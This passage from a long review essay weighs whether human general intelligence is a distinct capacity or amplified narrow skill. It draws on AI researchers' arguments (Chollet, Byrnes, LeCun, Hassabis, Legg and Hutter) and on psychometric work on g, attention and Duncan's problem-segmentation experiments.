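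The analogy with Turing-completeness also proves less than Ruthenis needs. As one commenter replied, the threshold for universal computation is extremely low. A row of black and white cells can meet it, even when each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Ordinary computers met it decades ago, and the commenter suspects that many animals have similarly general machinery. If general intelligence were like this, we would expect to find it almost everywhere.

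Turing-completeness also doesn't depend on speed. A short program could play perfect chess if it had time to examine every possible continuation. A chess master's advantage over this program is efficiency, which is a matter of degree.

Ruthenis answers that he doesn't equate general intelligence with Turing-completeness. In his view, a Turing-complete mind can represent any new situation, and general intelligence is a planning algorithm that can use whatever the mind represents, without practice. He thinks this algorithm is all-or-nothing because the machinery it depends on is. That doesn't follow, because plans can vary in quality even if a planner either can or can't accept every kind of representation.

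His theory is hard to test as well. Language models in 2023 could work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2 when told that "vulpnftj" equals −1, although they had almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. Ruthenis explains this with ready-made modules that have blanks for names and numbers, and more abstract modules above them that cover whole fields. He believes a system could answer nearly any prompt this way without being able to make a new module. Yet he concedes that nobody knows how to tell an advanced system of this kind from a weak general intelligence. A new general component might have few resources at first, seldom be used, or give way to habit, as it does in people who aren't concentrating.

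He also grants that a large enough stock of modules would, in the limit, amount to full general intelligence, but he objects that building one might be ruinously inefficient. So even on his account, the two kinds of mind differ in practice largely in efficiency.

### A separate faculty of judgement

Rafael Harth (2025), in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, divides intellectual work between two parts of the brain. A thought generator unconsciously produces the ideas that pop into a person's head, and a thought assessor consciously evaluates them, as when somebody mulls over a plan and gradually realises it is worse than it seemed. Harth says language models have a generator but no specialised assessor, and he credits Constantin with the central insight.

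He thinks the assessor matters most when each step of a problem depends on the one before, so that nobody can guess the answer in one go. In his example, seven cards, each showing a number, lie in a circle. Four consecutive cards each have two neighbours that show the same number as each other, while the other three each have neighbours that show different numbers. The task is to name numbers that would fit.

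You might start by making nearly all the numbers the same, as in 0-0-0-0-0-0-1. The second to fifth cards then have matching neighbours, but so does the seventh, which lies between two zeros. You might then alternate the numbers, but 0-1-0-1-0-1-0 also has five cards with matching neighbours, because the sixth card lies between two zeros. Changing the last card to a 2 fixes this, so 0-1-0-1-0-1-2 is a correct answer. Each failure suggests what to try next if you notice why it failed, and Harth thinks the assessor does this noticing.

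However, he adds in a footnote that there is a purely mechanical solution. You write down seven different letters, A-B-C-D-E-F-G, and apply the four conditions in turn. Suppose the second to fifth cards each have matching neighbours. The second card lies between A and C, so C becomes A. The third card then turns D into B, the fourth turns E into A, and the fifth turns F into B. The result is A-B-A-B-A-B-G, which is the same answer with letters instead of numbers. Someone who has this procedure needs hardly any judgement, but that doesn't explain how anyone thought of treating the conditions as equations.

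Harth tried the puzzle on several language models, with only a transcript or two from each. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and was wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning and was occasionally right. By early 2025, an ordinary DeepSeek model was checking its conclusions and starting again. It found the key idea several times, but its final answer was wrong, while DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, solved the puzzle. This is very little evidence, but the progress came from writing steps down, checking them and retrying, as the amplification view would predict. Harth himself accepts that a generator alone can in principle do any step-by-step reasoning.

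He expects the lack of an assessor to matter more when a step is hard to check. A chess player can verify that a knight move allows checkmate on the next turn, but without a chess engine can't easily verify that it is better to retreat a bishop to a square from which it can later defend the king. Creating a concept is one of these hard-to-check steps. "Dietary fibre" is one name for many different molecules, and no simple test could have shown in advance that grouping them would help people think about nutrition.

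Harth suggests that people, who are bad at long chains of reasoning, use concepts to manage work that depends on hundreds or thousands of steps. Most of the steps are hidden inside the concepts. A proof in modern algebra may take two sentences because earlier mathematicians spent years developing the ideas it uses.

This distinction is useful even if the brain has no separate assessor. On the amplification view, iteration repairs mistakes, but this requires some way to check the results. A chess player can play out a tactical idea and see whether it works, but someone inventing a concept may have to wait years to learn whether it was a good one.

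The evidence for a separate assessor is much weaker. Harth admits that the foundation of his model is shaky and says he couldn't defend it properly in under 20,000 words. One commenter objected that the brain doesn't use two completely different architectures, and Harth replied that he thinks it does. Even if he is right, the assessor might not be general. A chess master who can judge a position well may be bad at judging a business plan, so judgement could itself be a collection of narrow skills.

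Harth describes one kind of judgement that would be general, the ability to work out which past experience is relevant to a problem with no clear precedent, such as whether to leave a successful career. The amplification view has trouble explaining this ability. But Harth calls the idea extremely speculative and says he can't rule out that he is only measuring how far people agree with him.

### Learning a lot from a little

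Chollet proposes to judge intelligence by how a system became good at something. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned other things instead. That inference fails for machines, because developers can write their own knowledge into a program, or give it so much practice that it has little left to work out. In the extreme case, a program could store good responses to a huge number of situations in a video game, and deal with each new situation by looking up the most similar one. It could play superbly without having learned anything that would help it at other tasks.

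Chollet considers OpenAI Five close to this extreme. It learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knows or assumes at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. His formal version separates a learner from the "skill program" that it produces. The learner responds to training examples and uses the feedback to improve this program, which is then frozen and has to handle new situations without the learner's help. In outline, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising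 by the sum of priors and experience, so a system scores higher if it generalises further from less prior knowledge and experience.

Suppose two pupils know the same tables and learn long multiplication equally well, one from five worked examples and the other from fifty. The first is more intelligent by this measure, at least for that task, because they needed less experience to reach the same skill. A pocket calculator is better at multiplication than either pupil, but it gets no credit because its designers did the learning.

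This definition specifies what to measure, and Chollet built a set of puzzles, ARC, to go with it. But it does not show that people have a distinct capacity, since quite different mechanisms could make a learner efficient. A supporter of amplification might say that efficient learners simply have more old skills to recombine. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet himself says he isn't offering the one true definition.

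Chollet also supports the distinct-capacity view only in part, because he thinks that general intelligence is a matter of degree and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He argues that people learn quickly because evolution gave them useful assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. An infant who already expects objects to move as connected wholes, and not to vanish, has much less to learn. Part of what looks like a general ability to learn is therefore inherited knowledge. Chollet adds that other primates share most of this knowledge, so it can't be what sets humans apart. He treats built-in assumptions about how to learn, such as an expectation that events have causes, as a separate category and counts them as part of intelligence itself.

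### A simple core

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that a fairly simple learning algorithm, which language models lack, accounts for most of human intelligence. He places it in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex consists of about a hundred million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks all of it runs more or less one algorithm that learns from scratch. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this idea to Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. Byrnes adds that the brain's design has to fit into a rather small genome, that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, and that the same design later produced farming, computers and rockets.

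He compares how people and AI systems learn a new job. He would expect developers who wanted an AI system to run a restaurant to collect emails and files from many successful restaurateurs, or to build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human owner has ever prepared like that. Similarly, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within a few hours. The contrast is real, but a new restaurant owner has had decades to learn about food, money and people, and many restaurants fail.

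Byrnes also mentions children who grow up without a language and create one. This happened in Nicaragua, where deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s developed a sign language. They can't have learned its grammar from examples, because there were none. But the case could equally be evidence of a specialised talent for language. The language also took more than one generation of pupils to develop. Ann Senghas and colleagues reported in 2004 that children who joined later used separate signs for how something moved and where it went, while the first group had tended to combine the two in one sign.

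The argument from the genome is weaker than it looks. Our DNA can hold about 750 megabytes of information, which limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be. But the code that trains a language model is far shorter, and Byrnes thinks language models lack the core he has in mind, so a short description doesn't make a learning algorithm powerful. One commenter complained that Byrnes looks at the brain, which is messier than a language model, and infers something simpler than one. Another suspected that the cortex does much the same kind of thing as a language model, and that the important difference lies in the areas beneath it.

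If chimpanzees' cortex runs nearly the same algorithm as ours, the algorithm alone can't explain why they never took up farming. Byrnes could answer that humans have much more cortex to run it on. But then the two species would differ in scale, and language and accumulated knowledge might explain as much as the algorithm does.

### Old algorithms and rich content

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay objected that general problem-solving algorithms are old and simple, and achieve little by themselves. The objection applies to Byrnes as well. Examples of such algorithms include the General Problem Solver and AIXI, a theoretical scheme that plans with every possible computable model of its surroundings. No computer can run AIXI in full, and versions simple enough to run have managed little beyond small games. The commenter thinks other animals have general algorithms too, since they remember experiences,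 pursue goals and try different strategies. On this account, humans pulled ahead because language let them pool and pass on better content, such as concepts, rules of thumb and tools.

Ruthenis replied that the algorithm is useful only when it has a complicated model of the world and many rules of thumb to work with. A simple mind gives the algorithm little to plan with, so narrow tricks work better. This would explain why the small neural networks of the 1990s didn't develop the algorithm, and why researchers who tried to program intelligence by hand never found it.

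The reply answers the objection, but it also makes the two theories harder to tell apart. If the algorithm is nearly useless without content, ability should rise as content accumulates, whether or not other animals share the algorithm with humans. Ruthenis conceded that animals might have it and run it on poorer content.

Ruthenis then argued that culture depends on the general capacity. An animal that tries a new fruit learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether to eat it, whereas a person can hear a description of a game and plan a strategy before playing it. Ruthenis thinks language would be of little use to a creature that couldn't plan with concepts it had only heard about. The commenter answered that animals also learn by watching others and by building abstract models, so language could have extended abilities that were already there. They disagree about whether a creature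 that can plan with ideas from its own experience needs any further machinery to plan with ideas it has only been told about. The commenter called this an empirical question, and Ruthenis thought that going further would take mathematical models and experiments.

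## The case that human intelligence is not general

The amplification and distinct-capacity views both try to explain why people can learn so many different things. But Yann LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in December 2025 that human generality is an illusion. He thinks people seem general to themselves because they cannot conceive of the problems they are blind to.

No list of human achievements could refute this, since people can conceive of everything on the list. But the argument applies equally to any other mind, since a chimpanzee that could reflect on its own intelligence would also think it general. So LeCun needs separate evidence that human abilities are narrow, and he cites chess, which people understand but still play badly.

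### Chess and aircraft

A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so the next four moves can go roughly 1.5 million ways. A computer can examine them all in a second or so, while a person can follow only a few. According to The Decoder, LeCun attributes this difference to people's limited memory and how slowly they explore the possibilities. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that if people had general intelligence, a 30-dollar gadget couldn't beat them at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, isn't good at chess compared with the best computers.

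This shows that people play chess at a low level, but generality is the range of things someone can do. Somebody who speaks twelve languages with a strong accent has a broader ability than somebody who speaks one perfectly.

Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also cited human inventions, including chess, science and the Boeing 747. The two men weren't arguing about whether general AI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos a month later, Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level general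 intelligence.

His argument from computability is the weaker of the two because, like Ruthenis's analogy with Turing-completeness, it sets a standard that ordinary computers also meet. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are universal in this sense, and add that even if they are, real people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

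Aircraft are a better argument for generality. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", and designing a 747 wasn't one of those tasks. If they described the range more loosely, as planning, using tools and reasoning about space, it would include aircraft design but also most of engineering, and other people would call a specialisation that broad generality. However, a 747, like chess, is the work of many people, so it is poor evidence about any single mind.

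### Problems that no brain could learn

In an older interview on the AI Podcast, Yann LeCun gives two arguments that don't depend on chess. The first is a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring points in the scene. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in random order. Every signal would still arrive, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other children, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to others nearby. Learning to see depends on a built-in assumption that nearby points belong together.

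Experiments on ferrets show that the brain has some flexibility. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported in 2000 that ferrets could still respond to light as something they saw after surgery early in life redirected signals from the eye to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. But those signals kept much of their spatial order, so the result doesn't contradict LeCun.

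Yet people can unscramble such pictures with statistics and a computer, even if the visual cortex cannot. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so somebody with enough scrambled pictures could measure which fibres tend to carry similar signals and work out where each one belongs. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a program that recovers the layout of shuffled images from such correlations. This favours the amplification view, because people use a method to get round the limits of a specialised part of the brain.

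LeCun's second argument is based on counting possible tasks. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and a task assigns yes or no to each possible pattern. Two fibres have four patterns, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible tasks. Ten fibres have 1,024 patterns, and the number of tasks has 309 digits. For a million fibres, the number of tasks is $2^{2^{1,000,000}}$, and the visual cortex could learn only a vanishingly small fraction of them.

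Every physical device would also fail at almost all of these tasks. The tasks follow no rule, so doing one requires storing an answer for each pattern, and there are far more patterns than atoms in the observable universe. If failing at such tasks makes a mind specialised, then people and thermostats are both specialised, and the word doesn't distinguish between them.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, similarly argues that people would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computing machine chosen at random would do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict it, and asked how people specialise in thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialist. The essay's author gave an answer close to the amplification view, saying that a little understanding and planning may achieve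 a lot and that human societies took a long time to build up their present abilities.

### No free lunch

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun bases his claim on the "no free lunch" theorems, which he takes to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. The theorems themselves are about averages and can be illustrated with a lamp that has two switches.

Suppose a lamp with two switches is dark when both are off and lit when only one is on, whichever one that is. These three observations don't settle whether it will be lit when both are on. It will be if either switch can complete the circuit, but not if they work like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase. Of the 16 possible tables of results for two switches, exactly two fit the observations, and they give opposite answers. So if all 16 tables are equally likely, every way of guessing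 is right half the time.

David Wolpert proved a general version of this for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. A learner can gain an advantage only by treating some problems as more likely than others, and only if that assumption fits the problems it meets.

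The theorem rules out a mind that learns everything well, but Hassabis had already conceded that no such mind is possible. It also implies that, averaged over all possible problems, people do no better than chimpanzees or a coin flip. Since people learn algebra and chimpanzees don't, people's advantage must lie in the problems that arise in our world, where some patterns are much more common than others. People might do better on these problems because one general learning ability fits those patterns, or because many separate skills and methods each fit a few of them, and the theorem is compatible with both explanations.

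*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorems as "uninteresting" because a mind needs to perform well only in most environments. That is right if "most" means most environments a mind is likely to encounter. But if every possible environment counts equally, no mind does much better than chance in most of them either.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave universal intelligence an exact definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

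$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. For each environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, which is at most 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity, then adds up the results. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Complete success in the first therefore counts as much as complete success in 1,024 environments like the second.

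These weights let the measure avoid the no-free-lunch result. Patternless environments need long programs to describe them and so hardly count, which means an agent that looks for simple patterns scores well. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this makes the measure entirely subjective.

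Nobody can calculate an exact universal intelligence score. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", which means that a program can keep getting closer to the right value without ever being sure of reaching it.

Even with an exact score, we couldn't tell whether human breadth comes from amplifying narrow skill. The score is calculated from the rewards an agent earns, regardless of how it earns them. A thousand specialised programs working together would therefore score the same as a single learning algorithm that earned the same rewards.

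### Breadth as speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of generality. Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They would measure success by how quickly the system picks up new skills. This measure is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it doesn't take people as the standard.

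They expect specialists to outperform generalists because a system with finite resources can devote less to each task as it takes on more. For example, they think protein folding and laundry folding should be handled by different AIs. They also cite negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another, though they accept that learning one task can help with another when the two share a common structure.

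AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo, complicates this argument. It trained separately on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and in 2018 David Silver and colleagues reported that it had beaten Stockfish, a leading chess program that people had tuned for years. The training produced three specialists, but the algorithm was not specialised in any one game. People could be similar, since a surgeon and a chess master have very different skills but both acquired them with a human brain.

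Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". But the amplification and distinct-capacity views differ on how people do this, so calling the result specialised adaptation leaves the question open. Their own suggestions include elements of both views. They think quick adaptation needs a variety of models working together, which fits the amplification view. They also think it benefits from a world model, an internal simulation that predicts an action's results. LeCun told Manyika that people constantly use such a model to plan in situations they have never faced, which sounds very like a general-purpose ability to reason.

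### Minds that cannot be ranked

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to ranking minds at all. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A great many of both are possible, and there is no correct way to sort and weight them.

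Suppose a machine scores 9 for arithmetic and 2 for cooking, while a person scores 3 and 8. With equal weights they tie at 5.5. If arithmetic counts for 60 per cent, the machine wins by 6.2 to 5.0, and if cooking does, the person wins by 6.0 to 4.8. Legg and Hutter's choice of programming language can change rankings in the same way, on a much larger scale.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that human success depends heavily on familiar surroundings. Nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we can't sense electric fields in water. Still, they agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. When one mind can do nearly everything another can and a great deal more, it hardly matters how we weight each ability. We can therefore say that people are broader than chess programs without putting every mind on one scale.

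Some researchers conclude that general intelligence is not a unified capacity. Their argument is stronger against the idea that a single score can summarize intelligence than against the idea that a single mechanism produces it. One learning algorithm could produce very uneven abilities, given a lot of experience with music and none with algebra. They also rely on Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold, the finding that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others.

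### Where the other two views differ

Nobody in this dispute denies that people can learn an unusually wide range of things. Evidence on five points could help decide between the amplification and distinct-capacity views:

1. **Whether correlated abilities have a common cause.** A single capacity for reasoning behind people's scores on different tests would favour the distinct-capacity view. The amplification view can explain the same correlations by overlapping skills, or by differences in attention and schooling.
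2. **Whether methods transfer.** If learning a method in one subject helps people in very different ones, a modest stock of methods could produce a lot of breadth. If practice improves only what people practise, the amplification view has to show how they learned each field separately.
3. **Whether iteration adds up.** Long chains of easy steps can solve hard problems only if checking removes mistakes faster than new steps introduce them. Where it can't, the amplification view needs better individual steps, and must explain where those come from.
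4. **Whether training creates reasoning or arranges it.** Reinforcement learning might teach a language model to make better use of steps it could already take, as the amplification view would predict. It might instead produce a new way of reasoning that works across subjects, which would suit the distinct-capacity view better.
5. **Whether a learner can handle new problems and new jobs.** A learner that has only skills and methods should struggle when none of them fits, and should need a lot of practice to recover. One with a general-purpose capacity should cope after much less experience.

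## What the correlation between abilities shows

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well at Classics also tended to do well at mathematics, and even at telling musical notes apart. Researchers have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in almost every group of people and set of mental tests they have tried. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. At a correlation of 0.5, about two-thirds of the people who are above average on one test are also above average on the other.

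Statisticians find g by calculating the weighted average of all the test scores that accounts for the most variance, the usual measure of how widely scores differ between people. Suppose twelve tests correlate with one another at 0.5. The best weighted average then accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.5) ÷ 12, or 54 per cent, of the variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for a twelfth, or 8 per cent. Real batteries of tests usually give between 40 and 60 per cent. But the calculation uses only the correlations, so a large g is another way of describing the positive manifold and adds no evidence about what causes it.

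Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the regularity. Most psychologists accept the regularity but disagree about the capacity. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) note that when several tests load on one factor, the standard hypothesis is that they share a cause, but that a factor can exist without a shared cause.

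### Getting g without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate even if nobody has a general ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent elements, so that strength in one doesn't predict strength in another. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Any two tests share about 250 elements, so half of what determines one score also helps determine the other, and the scores correlate at 0.5.

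More generally, if two tests draw on fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $N$ elements, they share about $Np_1p_2$ of them. If every element varies equally between people, with a variance of 1, the scores have variances of $Np_1$ and $Np_2$ and a covariance of $Np_1p_2$. The expected correlation is then

$$r = \frac{N p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{N p_1 \times N p_2}} = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

For example, a test that uses 80 per cent of the elements and one that uses 20 per cent should correlate at 0.4. In Spearman's theory, each test measures g to some degree, and two tests correlate at the product of those degrees. Thomson's formula also multiplies two numbers, $\sqrt{p_1}$ and $\sqrt{p_2}$, one for each test. A test that uses half the elements therefore has the same correlations with other tests as one that measures g to a degree of 0.71, and we can't tell from the correlations alone which kind of test it is.

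Thomson's model supports the amplification view less than it seems to. The model matches human scores only if each test uses nearly half of all the elements, so a typical element helps with nearly half of all tests and is not a narrow skill. If each test used only 5 per cent of the elements, the expected correlation between tests would be 0.05. The model also does not easily explain why a stroke can take away much of a person's speech and leave their spatial reasoning largely intact. Thomson showed that g need not be one thing, but the elements he replaced it with are themselves fairly general.

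Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated and then help one another to grow. A child who knows more words gets more out of reading, and a child who reads well finds it easier to follow word problems in arithmetic. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit, K, plus a fraction c of the other ability:

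$$x_1 = K_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + c\,x_1$$

Solving these gives $x_1 = (K_1 + cK_2)/(1 - c^2)$, and the same for $x_2$ with the subscripts swapped. Each ability depends partly on the other's limit. If the limits are unrelated and equally variable, the abilities correlate at $2c/(1+c^2)$, which is 0.47 when $c$ is 0.25. With twelve abilities that all help one another, $c$ needs to be only about 0.064 to produce correlations of 0.5.

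Mutualism fits the amplification view better, since the abilities can start out narrow. It requires that learning in one area helps in others, but a direct effect of 6 per cent would be hard to detect in a training study.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) comes closest to combining narrow skill with focus. They propose that every test needs processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes, and executive processes, which control attention and keep the goal in mind. Many tests share the executive processes. Strength in a specific process can't make up for weakness in an executive one, so the executive processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose the chance of solving a problem is executive control multiplied by specific skill. Someone with a control of 0.5, a spatial skill of 0.9 and a verbal skill of 0.7 solves 45 per cent of the spatial problems and 35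 per cent of the verbal ones. Raising control to 0.95 would raise those scores to about 86 and 67 per cent.

On this theory, g summarises how well people do on tests that share some processes, and does not cause anything. But executive processes that help with nearly every demanding test are hardly narrow. The amplification view is compatible with these processes because it already includes focus. A defender of a distinct capacity could reply that general control over one's own thinking is much of what they meant by such a capacity.

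### The case for g as a cause

Defenders of a causal g have several good replies, and Krakauer summarises the main ones. Independently constructed test batteries give versions of g that correlate above 0.95. The factor also predicts job performance, education and health, and there is evidence of something similar in mice. It would be strange for g to appear so reliably if it were an accident of which tests psychologists chose.

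However, Thomson's model also predicts that different batteries will agree. If each test uses half of the elements, the total score on twelve tests will correlate at 0.92 with the total on another twelve. With twenty tests in each battery, the correlation rises to 0.95, because a larger battery covers more of the elements. The predictions about work and health also don't settle whether the abilities share a single cause, because an average of many useful abilities would predict success either way.

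Genetics gives a stronger reason to expect common causes. Robert Plomin and Yulia Kovas argued in 2005, mainly from twin studies, that largely the same genes influence different learning abilities. This could happen, Kaufman and colleagues suggest, if a mutation or a problem in development affects many cognitive mechanisms at once. But a cause like that isn't a capacity to reason. Rust can damage a car's brakes, doors and exhaust together, but that doesn't show that the car has a general faculty for operating them.

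A causal g would therefore support the distinct-capacity view only if the cause were something people do when they think. Attention is the most thoroughly studied candidate.

### Attention as the common ingredient

Randall Engle's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology studies attention control, which Tsukahara and colleagues (2020) describe as a general ability to engage the executive functions that guide a person's focus. They consider it a main source of differences in fluid intelligence, and suggest it may also explain why people who are good at fine sensory judgements tend to do well at complex reasoning.

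Mental speed, rather than attention, might explain why abilities correlate, because people whose mental operations all ran a little faster might do better on everything. Mashburn and colleagues (2023) describe one of the first direct comparisons of the two explanations, by Andrew Conway and colleagues in 2002. Participants took simple memory tests, in which they repeated lists of words, and complex ones, in which they had to remember items while doing something else in between. They also took timed tests of comparing patterns and copying symbols, and standard tests of fluid intelligence. Performance on the complex memory tests predicted fluid intelligence, while simple memory and speed added little. The two kinds of memory test differ mainly in the distraction, so Engle's group takes this result as evidence for attention.

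Alodie Rey-Mermet and colleagues reported in 2019 that tests intended to measure attention control correlated only weakly with one another. If attention control is a single ability, those tests should correlate much more strongly. The tests might be poor measures of it, or keeping your eyes off a flashing light and ignoring a misleading word might be separate skills.

The neuroscientist John Duncan and others identified a set of frontal and parietal brain regions that become active in many different demanding tasks, including tests of memory, switching attention and holding back a response. They call these regions the multiple-demand network. The same regions mattered in Woolgar and colleagues' study of brain damage. *Integrated intelligence from distributed brain activity* (Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara, 2020) suggests that the core process in fluid intelligence is focus and integration,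 which organises the parts of a mental operation into the structure the task needs.

Some of Duncan's evidence comes from what he calls goal neglect, in which people understand and remember instructions but don't follow them. *Binet's Error* describes a task in which pairs of letters and digits flash up rapidly. Participants have to read one side of each pair, report only the letters, and switch sides when they see a certain cue. Some people, especially patients with frontal damage, often show goal neglect on this task.

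*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports a related experiment, in which participants looked for targets according to several rules but needed only one at a time. Adding more rules made people with lower fluid intelligence do worse, even though each step was no more complicated than before. The extra rules seem to have made it harder for them to concentrate on the one they needed.

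### Problems that arrive already divided

In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (2017), Duncan, Daphne Chylinski and colleagues proposed and tested a more specific idea, that the critical ability in fluid intelligence is splitting a complex whole into simple parts and attending to each separately.

They adapted a standard puzzle in which three cells of a two-by-two grid contain figures and the participant works out what belongs in the fourth. The top-left figure relates to the top-right figure as the bottom-left figure relates to the answer. In the adapted version, each figure was a small circle with three features attached. One feature might keep its shape from left to right, so a square at the bottom left meant a square in the answer. Another might turn upside down, and a third might get longer. Each of these relations is very easy to see by itself.

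In ordinary versions of the puzzle, people choose from several complete answers, so they have to work out all the features and keep them in mind together. Duncan and his colleagues had participants draw the answer instead. They could draw one feature, forget it and go on to the next. The circle was already in the answer box, to make drawing easier. One experiment also had no time limit, which removed any advantage from thinking quickly.

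The adults did ten problems in this combined format and ten in a separated format, with each of the three features in its own grid. Adults with low fluid intelligence still did poorly on the combined problems, despite the reduced demands on memory and speed. Most of their mistakes disappeared on the separated problems. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), a summary from Duncan's own institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, adds that scores on the new test correlated strongly with scores on the Cattell Culture Fair, a traditional test of fluid intelligence. In a later summary, *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021), the institute says that problems become "trivially easy" when someone splits them in advance.

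O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, repeated the experiment with 115 children aged six to ten at four Irish primary schools. The children also did much better when the features were separate. But children with low fluid intelligence gained no more than the others, and neither did younger children compared with older ones. The results may differ from those for adults because able adults make few mistakes on the combined problems and so have little room to improve, whereas even able children have plenty.

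Dividing a problem into parts looks like a method. Descartes made it one of his four rules, and people can teach it. If low scorers hadn't learned the rule, differences in fluid intelligence would be partly differences in schooling, and the amplification view could easily explain them.

The experiments make that explanation unlikely. O'Brien and colleagues worked through examples with the children one feature at a time, explaining at each step what had changed and what belonged in the answer. The children then attempted ten combined problems with the same structure. Learning the right method minutes earlier helped them less than having the features laid out separately. They seem to have had trouble using the method, which takes focus. For each of a figure's three features, they had to ignore the other two and keep track of which ones they had finished.

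If Duncan is right about what the tests measure, a large part of fluid intelligence is the ability to apply easy skills one at a time without distraction. This is the best evidence in psychometrics for the amplification view. It may also explain why g is so broad, since almost any difficult task has parts that a person must attend to separately.

But the puzzles did not require people to work out the parts of the problem, as other problems do. The three features were visible, and the experimenters had already decided that these were the right parts. In the hall whose rows get longer towards the back, the useful step is to imagine a second hall facing the other way, and carefully examining each row does not reveal it. An engineer with a failing bridge or a doctor with a puzzling patient may not know what the parts are. Duncan's experiment shows that people differ in how well they can keep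 to a division of the problem, but it provides much less evidence about how anyone finds a good division, which is where a distinct capacity would be most useful.

*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* says it is still contentious whether fluid intelligence is one ability or a cluster of abilities. If it is a cluster, finding a way to divide a problem into parts might be a separate ability from following a division already given. Tests that always supply the parts would not reveal the difference.

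### Language models as test-takers

A test may measure one thing in people and something else in a machine. *The minimal computational substrate of fluid intelligence* describes LaMa, a neural network trained only to fill in missing regions of photographs of natural scenes. Without further training, it matched typical human scores on a short version of Raven's matrices, a widely used fluid-intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. LaMa's narrow training suggests that such puzzles may be solvable without reasoning. A person's score on the test is informative because it correlates with many other abilities, almost none of which LaMa has.

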